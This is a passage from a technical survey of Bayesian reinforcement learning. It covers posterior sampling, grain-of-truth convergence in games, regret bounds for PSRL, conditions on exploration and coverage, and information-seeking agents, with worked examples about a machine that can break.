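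The argument relies on the true environment keeping some posterior weight, so the agent always has some chance of sampling it and following the truly optimal policy. Any other candidate ρ that survives must therefore predict that policy's value correctly. Under ρ, the optimal policy for ρ has at least as high a value as the truly optimal policy. The agent sometimes follows the policy for ρ too, so ρ must also predict its value correctly. Hence the optimal policy for any surviving candidate is nearly optimal in the true environment. This excludes the pessimistic mistakes that trap Borkar and Varaiya's certainty-equivalent agent.

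In the upgrade example, after a failed test at step 1,000 the agent gives later upgrades a total probability of 1/1,002, so at most about one draw in a thousand leads to another test. Tests become rare but never stop, so the agent eventually finds the upgrade, but it also makes serious mistakes infinitely often. Convergence in mean requires only that these mistakes become improbable, and Leike, Lattimore and colleagues give an example in which the stronger, almost-sure convergence fails.

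If the environment is also recoverable and the discounting is regular enough, the regret per step tends to zero, though the theorem gives no rate. Over a limited time, Thompson sampling can do much worse than the Bayes-optimal policy. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.99 per step, and one of 1,000 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. The Bayes-optimal agent takes the 0.99 and has a regret of 10 over 1,000 steps. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other options before finding the best one, for a regret of about 500.

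### Agents in each other's worlds

The grain of truth is hard to secure when the environment contains other learners. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this case in 1993 using infinitely repeated games. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's moves and plays a best response to its beliefs about the others. If these beliefs satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition, the players' forecasts merge with the truth. Play then comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

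Each player's set of candidates must therefore include the strategies the others actually play, which are best responses to the others' own sets. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the candidates are strategies that cooperate until a given step, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any prior over these strategies is also in the set. Once the set includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may lie outside it.

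Larger sets of environments are difficult because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. If two players try to predict each other by simulation, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither computation ends. John Nachbar proved, as did Dean Foster and Peyton Young, that several natural requirements on such sets can't all hold at once.

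Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoid the regress with a reflective oracle, a device that answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if the program itself queries the oracle. A program could query whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then output the less likely value. In that case the oracle answers at random, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer counts as wrong. The class of environments that programs with such an oracle can compute includes every computable environment, as well as environments containing Bayes-optimal agents whose priors cover the whole class. An algorithm can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely, but it doesn't show how close the approximation is.

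Bayesian players who don't know what game they are in may never learn to play best responses, even if their priors contain a grain of truth. In matching pennies, the first player wins if two coins match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose a dogmatic prior keeps the first player repeating heads, heads, tails, and another keeps the second playing heads every time. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Both predict their own results correctly, though either could win every round by changing its play. If the players use Thompson sampling instead, then in any computable game, known or unknown, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response tends to one.

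Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, write that it had not fully proved Kalai and Lehrer's own case, in which the players know the game. They construct a single strategy within the class that gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other strategy in the class gives it. A player who expects opponents to follow this strategy has a best response within the class, so the condition for merging holds for every player. Bayesian players then approach equilibrium play without added exploration. All of them must use the same oracle, which is a strong form of prior agreement.

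### Agents that predict themselves

All candidates so far have assigned the same probabilities to the agent's own actions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues drop this assumption in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about whole universes, including themselves, and predict their own actions along with their observations. Candidates can differ in the actions they predict, so the agent's own choices become evidence about the rest of the world.

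Two copies of one program playing the prisoner's dilemma once would both defect in a Nash equilibrium. But an embedded agent that expects similar agents to act alike can treat its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if such agents' priors contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about these similarities. They then use reflective oracles to build a universal prior that has the required grain of truth.

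### Language models as players

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies Kalai and Lehrer's argument to agents built on language models. Because these models choose their outputs partly at random, Kang doesn't assume exact best responses. Instead, the agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy from the posterior and plays a best response to it. The theorem assumes a finite set of strategies that includes the opponent's true one, requires that the posterior eventually rule out alternatives that would change the agent's best response, and excludes a class of games in which learning and optimizing conflict. Forecasts of play can become accurate even if the posterior never settles on one strategy.

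Kang tested this by having the open model Qwen 3.5-27B play against itself in five repeated games, with 20 runs of at least 200 rounds each. In rounds 190 to 200, a simple method that predicts the opponent's next move and responds to it always produced moves consistent with some equilibrium. The prompt also described a particular cooperative strategy and told the agent to expect it. The sampling method followed that strategy in at least 99.5% of late rounds, compared with 0% for the simple method and for the model acting without explicit reasoning. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy rewards, the sampling method followed the strategy in 73% to 79% of late rounds, and the other two in at most 15%.

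The experiment tests whether a model can carry out a plan once it has suitable beliefs. The menu of strategies supplied the grain of truth, and a separate procedure evaluated the candidate responses by simulation. If the opponent's strategy is missing from the menu, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent has the same problem as any learner whose candidates are all wrong.

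## 2013 to 2026: posterior sampling by agents that seek reward

The theorem that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal covers almost any environment but gives no rate. For Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, researchers have since proved how much reward a Thompson sampling agent loses while it learns. Their results also show how little of the transition model it needs to learn.

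### The algorithm

William Thompson proposed sampling from the posterior in 1933, for comparing two unknown probabilities. Malcolm Strens applied the idea to Markov decision processes in 2000, mainly as a heuristic. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved that it works. Their version, PSRL, divides time into episodes of fixed length:

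1. Start with a prior over transition models, and over rewards if those are unknown.
2. At the start of an episode, draw one model at random from the current posterior.
3. Compute the policy that would be best if the drawn model were true.
4. Follow that policy until the episode ends, recording every transition.
5. Update the posterior by Bayes' rule and go back to step 2.

The agent that has run the machine slow 125 times and never fast draws a slow risk close to 0.10, but its drawn fast risk can be anywhere between 0 and 1. With the earlier rewards of 1 and 2, running fast is best if the drawn fast risk is below about 0.70. The agent therefore runs fast in the next episode with probability about 70%, which is also the probability it gives to fast running being best. It explores because its draws vary, without any added bonus for trying new things.

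The certainty-equivalent agent that considered only the pairs (0.10, 0.30) and (0.10, 0.90) got stuck when its first fast step broke the machine. Posterior sampling avoids this because the true pair still has probability 1/4 after that breakage, so the agent draws it one time in four and runs fast again. Each fast step adds about 1.03 nats of evidence for the true pair on average, so a few more are usually enough to identify it.

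Asmuth, Li and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent that draws new models too often can keep switching plans without completing any, while one that draws them too rarely wastes what it has learned. Their algorithm, BOSS, draws several models whenever the number of observations of some state-action pair reaches a threshold, and acts on the most favourable combination of them. They tested it on a chain of five states, where the best policy earns an average total reward of 3,677 in 1,000 steps. BOSS earned 3,003 when it treated every state-action pair as a separate unknown, less than the 3,158 earned by Strens's simpler method of drawing a single model. BOSS earned 3,657 when it was given the information that all pairs shared one unknown slip probability.

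### Average regret and regret in one world

Osband and colleagues bounded the Bayesian regret, which is the agent's regret averaged over the randomness of the data and over true models drawn from the agent's own prior. For S states, A actions, episodes of length τ and T steps in total, this regret is at most of order τS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, whatever the prior.

Given the history at the start of an episode, the true model and the drawn model have the same distribution, so they have the same expected best reward. In the formula for regret, the proof therefore replaces the unknown best reward in the true world with the best reward in the drawn model, which the agent has just computed. Expected regret is then the expected difference between the reward the drawn model predicts for the chosen policy and the reward the policy actually receives. So the agent loses reward on average only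 where the drawn model is wrong about situations the policy visits, and those visits provide the data to correct it. After n visits to a state-action pair, the error in its transition probabilities is about √(S/n), and adding up these errors over all visits gives the bound.

In one fixed world the argument no longer applies, because the true model isn't a random draw. The average regret still gives a bound for any world with positive prior probability. If the prior gives a world probability 1/1,000, the expected regret there is at most 1,000 times the average, so it still grows no faster than √T up to logarithms. But a uniform prior on the machine's two risks gives the exact pair (0.10, 0.30) probability zero. The bound then covers only the average over a region, such as the pairs within 0.01 of the truth in each coordinate, so the true model could be an exception, as with Doob's theorem.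 That region has probability 0.0004, which makes the bound 2,500 times larger.

PSRL did much better in simulations than the theory guaranteed. In RiverSwim, a standard test, six states form a chain and the agent can swim left with the current or right against it. Swimming right often fails, but the large reward is at the right-hand end. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, PSRL had a total regret of about 69, compared with about 1,260 for UCRL2, which keeps a confidence interval for every transition probability and reward and acts on the most favourable model that fits them. The theoretical bound, even without its constant and logarithm, is about 17,000 here, more than the 10,000 that the agent could lose. RiverSwim was also not drawn from the agent's prior, so the guarantee, which averages over that prior, didn't strictly apply.

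Later work improved the averaged bound, at first by assuming more about the prior. In 2017 Osband and Van Roy removed a factor of √S for priors that treat each state-action pair independently with a Dirichlet distribution. A 2023 analysis assumed posterior consistency. Goo and Hong (2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that neither assumption is necessary. For K episodes of length H, in which the transition probabilities may differ from stage to stage, the average regret of unmodified PSRL is of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithms and a term that hardly grows with K. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in K for every prior.

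The analysis was difficult because the agent computes the value of each future state from the drawn model, so errors in the model's transition probabilities and errors in its values depend on each other. Earlier proofs allowed for the worst combination, which added a factor of √S to the regret bound. Goo and Hong compare both the drawn model and the true model with the observed transition frequencies. This splits the total error into the drawn model's deviation from the frequencies, weighted by its own values; the true model's deviation, weighted by the true values; and a remainder that depends on the difference between the two sets of values. Only the remainder has the factor √S, and the remainder shrinks as the regret does.

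Their theorem requires neither prior mass near the truth nor posterior consistency. Suppose that, as before, a breakage at fast speed ruins a part that costs 5, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to each of the pairs (0.10, 0.30) and (0.10, 0.90). Running slow is best under both pairs, so the agent always runs slow and has zero regret, although it never learns which pair is true.

There are also guarantees for one fixed world. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that a modified version of the algorithm has near-optimal worst-case regret whenever the agent can get from any state to any other. Gopalan and Mannor instead analyzed the unmodified algorithm.

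### Gopalan and Mannor's conditions

Gopalan and Mannor study an agent that acts without resets and seeks a high long-run average reward. They treat the prior as a setting of the algorithm and don't assume that the true model is drawn from it. The agent draws a new model each time it returns to a chosen start state, so the intervals between draws vary in length.

Label the models by θ and the true one by θ*. For a fixed policy c, write π_c(s) for the long-run share of steps that the policy spends in state s in the true world. The policy-weighted KL divergence is

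D_c(θ*‖θ) = sum over states s of π_c(s) × K(p_θ*(·|s,c(s)), p_θ(·|s,c(s))).

If the agent has followed each policy c for V_c steps, the posterior weight of θ is roughly proportional to

prior weight of θ × exp(−sum over c of V_c × D_c(θ*‖θ)).

The start state must recur under every policy the agent might choose, all log-likelihood ratios must share a common bound, and the best policy is assumed to be unique for simplicity. When transitions occur about as often as expected, the posterior probability of drawing a model whose best policy is the true one must also stay above some positive number.

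The remaining condition concerns the prior mass near the truth. For an agent, nearness to the truth depends on which policies it has used, whereas Schwartz's KL support condition assumes that the data cover everything. Suppose the agent has used each policy c in k_c of k intervals, and the intervals for policy c have average length τ_c. The expected evidence against θ is then the sum over policies of k_c × τ_c × D_c(θ*‖θ). Gopalan and Mannor require that there be constants a₁ and a₂ such that, however the k intervals are divided among the policies, the models for which this sum is at most 1 nat have total prior probability at least a₁k^(−a₂). They describe this as extending the usual KL condition to partial observations.

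Suppose the agent has run the machine slow a million times and fast 100 times. The neighbourhood contains the models whose slow risk is within about 0.0004 of 0.10 and whose fast risk is within about 0.065 of 0.30. A uniform prior gives this neighbourhood a probability of about 0.00009, which is small but shrinks only as a power of the number of steps. If the agent had never run the machine fast, the neighbourhood would include every possible fast risk. A prior like the one in Mildner's coin example fails the condition, because its mass near the truth shrinks faster than any power.

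a₂ can be zero when the list of candidate models is finite and the prior gives the true model positive probability. Gopalan and Mannor also check the conditions for a process with two states and two actions, using a uniform prior on its four transition probabilities that keeps each one away from 0 and 1.

### The logarithmic bound

Under these conditions, for any δ > 0, the number of steps up to time T on which the agent takes an action other than the best policy's is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

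B + C ln T

for all sufficiently large T. B depends on δ, the true model and the prior, but not on T. C depends on how easily the data distinguish the models.

The proof groups the wrong models by what can be learned about them by following the best policy. For a finite list of models, the argument is roughly as follows.

As in the proof for general environments, the true model keeps enough posterior weight that the agent draws it, and so follows the best policy, in at least a constant fraction of intervals.

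Each use of the best policy gives evidence against models that are wrong about the dynamics under that policy, so their posterior probability falls exponentially and the agent draws them only a bounded number of times.

*Models that correctly predict the results of the best policy but recommend another one take longer to rule out.* Following the best policy gives no evidence against them, so the evidence comes only from the agent's mistakes, when it follows another policy. The agent keeps making these mistakes until the evidence reaches about ln T nats. The posterior probability of such a model is then about 1/T, so the agent expects to draw it about once in the remaining steps.

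C measures the largest number of these mistakes possible, over every order in which they could happen, before all of the bad policies have dropped out. A bad policy drops out once enough evidence has accumulated against every model that recommends it. Evidence from one bad policy can also count against models that recommend another, so C can be far smaller than the number of policies.

The number of wrong actions grows logarithmically, but the bound on the shortfall in collected reward is weaker, of order √T. Even the best policy's total reward fluctuates by about √T.

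### The queue experiment

Gopalan and Mannor tested the algorithm on a queue that holds at most 50 packets, so it has 51 states. In each step, slow service completes a packet with probability 0.3 and fast service with probability 0.8. Fast service subtracts 25 from the reward and slow service subtracts nothing. Each waiting packet subtracts 1 per step, and each completed packet adds 200. The probability that a new packet arrives varies with the length of the queue along a bell-shaped curve, and the agent knows everything except the centre and width of that curve. Its prior is uniform over 190 combinations of the two.

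There are 2⁵¹ (about 2 × 10¹⁵) ways to assign a service speed to each queue length, too many for an agent to test each policy separately. But every step gives information about the unknowns, as in Gopalan and Mannor's simpler queue. Over 1,000 runs at each horizon up to a million steps, posterior sampling had much lower regret than UCRL2 as the horizon grew. Gopalan and Mannor think this is because UCRL2 updates its estimate for a queue length only when the queue has that length.

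The comparison measures the value of knowing the shape of the arrival curve as much as the value of posterior sampling, because UCRL2 wasn't given that shape. The prior described in the paper includes widths of 0.2 and 0.4 times the number of states but not the true 0.3, so the theorem for finite lists doesn't strictly cover the experiment. The algorithm still did well.

### Good reward with a poor model

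If the number of mistakes grows logarithmically, so does the number of observations of bad actions. In the earlier example of the machine with the ruined part, running slow is best, and we now treat the risks of running fast and running slow as separate unknowns. If C were 1, the agent would run fast about 14 times in a million steps, since the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. Its posterior standard deviation would then be about 0.12 for the risk of running fast and about 0.0003 for the risk of running slow.

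Setting C to 1 illustrates only the order of growth. Fast running is best in this example if its risk is below 0.175, and each fast step gives only about 0.047 nats of evidence against a model with that risk. Ruling out that model at odds of a million to one takes about 300 fast steps, so C is nearer 21. The standard deviation for the fast risk is then 0.027, still 80 times that for the slow risk, and continuing to a billion steps would only reduce it to 0.022. The agent loses about 250 units of reward out of 833,000 by taking those 300 steps. It has no use for a more accurate estimate of the fast risk, because it already knows that running fast is a bad idea.

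The model may matter for other reasons, for example if someone changes the price of the part or wants to know the risks before selling the machine. Li and Laber (2019), in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions in Markov Decision Process*, study when the posterior contracts around the whole transition model. They extend Birgé's condition for Markov chains to agents by requiring that, whatever has happened so far, the agent has at least a certain chance of visiting each state-action pair within the next few steps. This minimum chance may decline over time, but the contraction rate then depends on the sum of the declining chances instead of the number of steps. For tasks with separate episodes, they drop the condition but measure error with weights that favour the pairs the policy visits early and often and ignore the pairs it never reaches.

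Plain posterior sampling doesn't meet the condition, so Li and Laber add a small probability δ_t of choosing an action at random at step t. If the best action in each state is better than the others by a fixed margin, the whole posterior contracts, and the number of wrong actions grows only slightly faster than the sum of the δ_t. With δ_t = 1/√t, for example, the agent running the machine makes about 2,000 random choices in a million steps, and about 830 of these are fast runs on a working machine. Those runs alone would reduce the standard deviation for the fast risk to about 0.016, but the agent would lose about 700 units of reward. Under this schedule the error falls like T^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. Under the logarithmic schedule it falls like 1/√(ln T), and reducing it tenfold from 0.027 would take more steps than any machine could run.

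### When the agent learns everything anyway

The trade-off disappears if the actions that earn reward also identify the model. In 2017 Michael Jong Kim proved that posterior sampling learns the true parameter exponentially fast when there are finitely many candidates and every action in every state helps distinguish any two of them. Many practical problems fail this condition. *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions* (Gimelfarb and Kim, 2023) replaces it with a weaker one.

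Here an action is informative in a state if every two candidates give different distributions for its results. In at least one state, the best policy for each candidate must take an informative action. The agent must also return to that state often enough, whichever of these policies it mixes. If the prior gives every candidate positive probability, the expected posterior probability of wrong candidates after t steps is then at most a × exp(−bt), for positive constants a and b that depend on the true parameter. The average regret per step over T steps falls like 1/T, so total regret stays bounded.

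One of their examples is a server that the agent can open or close to new customers. While it is closed, the agent observes no arrivals. But if the toll per customer is high enough compared with the cost of waiting, it is best to open an empty server whatever the arrival rate. The agent therefore opens the server each time it empties, and learns about the arrival rate. A shop that restocks whenever it has sold out of everything works in the same way.

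The third group of wrong models in Gopalan and Mannor's proof is empty here, because following the best policy produces evidence against every wrong model. The agent therefore makes only a bounded number of mistakes. The machine with two unknown risks has no special state, but its working state becomes special if the agent knows that fast running triples the risk. If the prior then gives equal probability to slow-running risks of 0.10 and 0.20, the expected posterior probability of the wrong value after 1,000 working steps is below 0.00003, whatever speeds the agent uses.

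The speed depends on having finitely many candidates. With a continuous range of slow risks, the posterior contracts only at the usual rate of 1/√t.

Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, extend the result to very general sets of states and actions and to agents that discount future rewards. With finitely many candidates, the posterior probability of the true candidate tends to one almost surely, and the expected loss in future reward vanishes exponentially fast. The economists' discounting agents often stopped learning, but Adelman and colleagues rule this out by assuming informativeness conditions based on KL divergence. They also assume that the agent can move from any state to any region of the state space in one step with positive probability density, which excludes cases such as a machine that can break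 permanently.

### How fast the best policy can emerge

Between learning the whole model and merely earning reward lies the task of becoming sure which policy is best. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* gives the limit for this task explicitly. After t episodes, the posterior probability that some other policy is best can't, in the long run, fall faster than exp(−Γt). The constant is

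Γ = max over exploration policies of [min over rival models of the expected KL divergence per episode],

where the rivals are the models in which the true best policy is no longer best. The expected divergence is the policy-weighted one, summed over an episode and including the evidence from rewards. So the agent looks for the policy that gives the most evidence against the rival that is hardest to exclude. The theorem assumes a unique best policy and a posterior built from independent priors for each stage, state and action.

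The same formula applies to the machine with the ruined part if evidence is counted per working step. The rival model that is hardest to rule out has a slow risk of about 0.19 and a fast risk of about 0.20. The best exploration policy runs fast on about 80% of working steps, although running slow earns more reward, and gains about 0.030 nats per step. At that rate, the posterior probability that running fast is best falls to about one in a million after about 460 working steps. A plain posterior sampling agent runs fast exactly when it draws a model in which running fast is best. It does so about 21 ln T times in T steps, so the posterior probability of such models must be about 21/t after t steps, and it takes about 21 million working steps to fall to one in a million.

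The paper's algorithm, PIPS, attains the limit. In each episode it computes the best policy for the observed frequencies, then draws from a widened posterior until it finds a model with a different best policy. It explores mostly where this model and the observed frequencies differ most in KL divergence, and occasionally visits randomly chosen state-action pairs. In experiments, its advantage over PSRL and other methods was greatest in an environment where the only reliable way to reach certain states is to take a bad action first. PSRL soon stops taking that action, so it rarely collects the data needed to find the best action in those states.

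PIPS approaches the limit only as the number of episodes grows, and the theorem doesn't bound how long that takes for a given number of states and actions. Like the other guarantees here, the theorem assumes the agent can draw exact samples from its posterior, which is easy for a model based on transition counts but not for a neural network.

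## 2013 to 2026: exploring in order to learn the model

A posterior sampling agent stops trying an action once it is fairly sure that the action is bad, so its estimate of what that action does stays rough. An agent must keep taking such actions for its whole transition model to converge, which lowers its reward.

### The coverage condition

In a finite problem with a separate Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair, only transitions from a pair change the agent's beliefs about it. The posterior is therefore consistent exactly when the agent visits every pair infinitely often, which is called the coverage condition. If pairs share parameters, the agent only needs to keep returning, for each wrong candidate model, to some pair where that model's predictions are wrong.

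The number of visits sets the rate. Suppose the prior for a pair amounts to c imaginary observations and the agent has visited the pair N times. If it now gives some next state probability m, the posterior standard deviation of that probability is

√(m(1 − m)/(c + N + 1)),

which falls like 1/√N. After 125 slow steps with 12 breakages, it is 0.027 for the machine's slow risk but still 0.29 for the fast risk. The whole model therefore contracts only as fast as its least visited pair allows.

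Little and Sommer (2011), in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, measure an agent's progress by its missing information, the sum over all state-action pairs of the KL divergence between the true next-state distribution and the agent's estimate. Unlike the policy-weighted divergence, this sum weights all pairs equally, including those the agent never visits. They prove that the posterior mean has the lowest expected missing information of any estimate.

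### Error bars when the agent chooses its data

The visit counts alone determine the posterior's width, but the actual error may not match it, because an agent's choices can depend on earlier outcomes. For example, if the true risk of breakage is 0.30 and an agent stops running fast after the first breakage, the frequency of breakages in its fast runs will average 0.52, because an early breakage ends the experiment before further runs can lower the frequency.

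Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2025), in *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains*, prove that the error does match in the long run under two conditions. Their result covers policies that change over time and depend on the history.

- Returns: after its i-th visit to a pair, the agent's expected wait until the next visit grows no faster than i^α, for some α below 1.
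- Forgetting: changing the state and action at one step changes the probabilities of later events by amounts whose sum stays bounded.

Let p be a transition probability and N the number of visits to its state-action pair. The error of the observed frequency, multiplied by √N, tends to a normal distribution with variance p(1 − p). Errors at different pairs become independent in the limit. The policy affects the formula only through N.

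The proof extends a construction that Patrick Billingsley published in 1961. Each state-action pair has a stack of cards, and each card holds a next state drawn independently in advance. Every visit uses the top card, so the policy affects only how quickly each stack is used up. The two conditions make the number of cards used nearly predictable, so luck has little effect on when the agent stops. The agent that gives up after one breakage violates the first condition.

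The second condition is hard to check for a learning agent. Su and colleagues give a simpler test for the part that concerns the agent's policy. A policy passes if each action depends only on a fixed number of recent steps. The test doesn't cover a Bayesian agent, whose actions depend on its whole history through the posterior.

### How quickly exploration can thin out

The simplest way to guarantee coverage is to choose an action at random now and then. Hu, Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm that does so with probability t^(−a) at step t, for some a between 0 and 1/2. They assume that the process is ergodic, meaning that under every fixed policy it settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. With probability one, the error in every transition probability is then at most a constant times

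√(ln t / t^(1−a))

for all large t. The agent visits each state on a steady share of steps, so it tries each action there at least about t^(1−a) times, and the error is about one over the square root of that. The logarithm is the price of a bound that holds at all late times at once. The result is for observed frequencies, but a Dirichlet posterior mean differs from the frequency only by a term of order 1/N, so it converges at the same rate.

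The table compares several schedules on the machine with the ruined part. Running slow is best for this machine and earns about 833,000 in a million steps. The agent runs slow except when it picks a speed at random, and each fast run reduces its earnings by about 0.83.

| Chance of a random speed at step t | Fast runs in a million steps | Posterior standard deviation of the fast risk | Reward lost |
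|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 357,000 | 0.0008 | 298,000 |
| t^(−1/4) | 17,500 | 0.0035 | 14,500 |
| t^(−1/2) | 830 | 0.016 | 700 |
| 1/t | 6 | about 0.16 | 5 |
| 1/t² | fewer than 1 | about 0.25 | less than 1 |

Both theorems require a < 1/2. On the schedule t^(−a), the wait after the i-th visit is roughly i^(a/(1−a)), which satisfies the return condition of Su and colleagues only if a < 1/2. Hu and colleagues use an inequality that allows the visit count to fluctuate by about √t, which could be as large as the count itself when a ≥ 1/2. These restrictions come from the proofs, since the agent's visits keep accumulating and the posterior still contracts for every a up to 1.

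These results do not extend beyond a = 1. Su and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of taking an action in some state have a finite sum over time, the expected number of visits to that state-action pair is finite. No estimator can then have errors that shrink reliably, however slowly, for every possible transition model.

### Information as a reward

Random exploration wastes steps on pairs the agent already knows well. An alternative is to reward the agent for information. The information gain from an observation is the reduction it causes in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the unknown parameters. Before acting, the agent can compute the expected gain as

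the posterior average, over candidates θ, of K(prediction of θ, averaged prediction of all candidates).

If all the candidate models predict the same distribution, the expected information gain is zero, however random the outcome. In the machine example, after the 125 slow steps, the expected gain is 0.004 nats for another slow step and 0.193 nats for a first fast step. An agent that maximizes only expected information gain would therefore take a fast step next.

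Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. In a noisy environment those errors never disappear, so the agent can get stuck watching something unpredictable, such as a television showing static.

Little and Sommer tested information-seeking agents in simulated worlds, including mazes of 36 rooms with hidden transporters. In a maze, an agent can observe transitions only from the room it is in, and the most informative ones may be several rooms away, so it has to plan its movements to learn efficiently.

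Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter (2013) studied an agent whose only reward is information and whose prior can cover any countable class of environments. They showed that, unlike AIXI, it learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take. The argument is simplest when the prior has finite entropy, because the agent can't expect to gain more information in total than that entropy. The information it expects to gain in the future therefore shrinks to zero. Because it always follows the most informative policy, every other policy must also offer almost no information. The true environment keeps some posterior weight, so the agent's averaged prediction must be nearly correct for every policy, at least over the part of the future that the agent cares about.

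In the opposite direction, Caron and colleagues prove that the information reward tends to zero if the posterior is consistent. For a Gaussian process prior whose smoothness matches that of the true dynamics, they bound the reward by the posterior's contraction rate. In the machine example, the reward falls faster than this bound, like 1/(2N), because KL divergence is roughly quadratic in small errors. The result assumes consistency and uses a contraction rate for passive sampling, so it doesn't show that an agent pursuing the reward will achieve coverage.

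Caron and colleagues regard the fading as an advantage because a permanent bonus would distort the agent's behaviour, but it is a problem for learning the whole model. Suppose the agent adds 100 times the expected information gain to its ordinary reward. A fast step then earns a bonus of about 100/(2N) but gives up 0.83 in ordinary reward, so the agent stops running fast after about 60 tries, with a standard deviation of 0.06 for the fast risk. Methods that count visits usually add a bonus proportional to 1/√N, which fades more slowly but also becomes too small to justify exploring unless its weight grows.

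### The active inference theorem

A theorem from February 2026 specifies how large that weight must be. It concerns active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent weighs information against expected cost in a single objective. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, consider an agent that can make any query x at each step and chooses the one that maximises

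β × (expected information gain from x) − (expected cost of x).

The weight β is called curiosity, and it can change from step to step. The candidates form a discrete set, and no state carries over between queries. The theorem has three conditions:

- Finite prior entropy: the prior over candidates has finite entropy H₀.
- Distinguishable observations: at each step, the expected cost of the chosen query is higher under the wrong candidates, on average, than under the truth. The difference is at least A.
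- Enough curiosity: for at least one query, β times the expected information gain is at least the expected cost.

If B is the largest curiosity used, the expected posterior probability of the wrong candidates falls to ε within BH₀/(Aε) steps.

The first condition is mild, since any finite list of candidates satisfies it. To test the others, suppose a mechanic repairs the machine after every step and each breakage carries a penalty of 1. The agent starts with even odds on the pairs (0.10, 0.30) and (0.10, 0.90), and the first is true. Only fast steps give information. β must be at least 3 at first, 39 once the wrong pair's probability falls to 0.01, and 380 once it falls to 0.001. β must keep growing because the agent expects to learn less from each fast step as it becomes more certain, while the penalty for a breakage stays the same.

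The second condition is the most demanding because it compares costs instead of probabilities. When (0.10, 0.30) is true, the wrong pair predicts more breakages at fast speed, and A is 0.6. When (0.10, 0.90) is true, the wrong pair predicts fewer, so the condition fails, although fast runs would identify the truth just as easily. For any given beliefs, A can't be positive for every candidate that might be true, because the true candidate must have a lower cost than the average of its rivals. If queries have zero cost, A is zero and the bound is infinite, even though the agent can then learn as much as it likes.

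Where the theorem applies, its bound is loose. With ε = 0.01 and B = 39, it gives about 4,500 steps, but 17 fast runs are enough. The proof equates the expected information gain with the expected fall in entropy, which holds on average over truths drawn from the prior. For one fixed truth, the bound must be divided by that truth's prior probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees may be conservative. In their simulations, learning stalled when curiosity was too low or when the wrong candidates predicted lower costs than the truth.

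### What partial coverage leaves open

If an agent visits only some state-action pairs infinitely often, its posterior contracts to the set of models that are correct about those pairs. The prior and the few observations the agent made elsewhere determine how probability is spread within that set. Suppose the agent knows only that running fast is riskier than running slow. Its prior for the slow risk is uniform between 0 and 1, and its prior for the fast risk is uniform between the slow risk and 1, so it first expects a fast risk of 0.75. After a million slow steps it knows that the slow risk is 0.10, and its posterior for the fast risk is uniform between 0.10 and 1, with mean 0.55. The estimate has fallen without a single fast run, but more slow running will not change it further.

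Partial coverage does more damage to estimates of long-run reward. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) studies an agent that directly learns the optimal value of each action, which is the total future reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Each visited state-action pair gives an equation that links its value to the best value available in the next state. If the agent hasn't tried every action in that next state, it can know exactly where the first action leads and still not know its value, because infinitely many sets of values generally satisfy the equations. The posterior spreads over all of them unless the prior is narrow.

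### The price of exploration

In many applications, each observation is expensive. Hu and colleagues give the examples of a company testing prices on real customers before a product launch and animal studies in which each sample is a full course of treatment. They therefore aim only to identify the best policy within a fixed budget of observations. In a grid world with 16 states and 4 actions, their method found the best policy in more than 90% of 50 runs after 800 steps.

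Irreversible actions make coverage impossible, because an agent that can't return to a state can't keep visiting its state-action pairs. Ergodicity and the return condition of Su and colleagues both exclude such cases. Hu and colleagues note that if some states can't be reached from others, a single trajectory may not be enough even to identify the best policy. The agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter avoids actions that it expects to lead into inescapable traps, because it could learn nothing more there, so it leaves those actions untested.

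Suppose each fast run has a small, unknown probability of destroying the machine. An agent with one machine can run it fast until it is destroyed, but then the agent can collect no more data. With a uniform prior, the posterior standard deviation of that probability is then about 70% of the agent's estimate, however small the probability is. The relative error falls as one over the square root of the number of machines destroyed, so learning the probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 100 machines.

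## 2018 to 2026: neural world models and approximate posteriors

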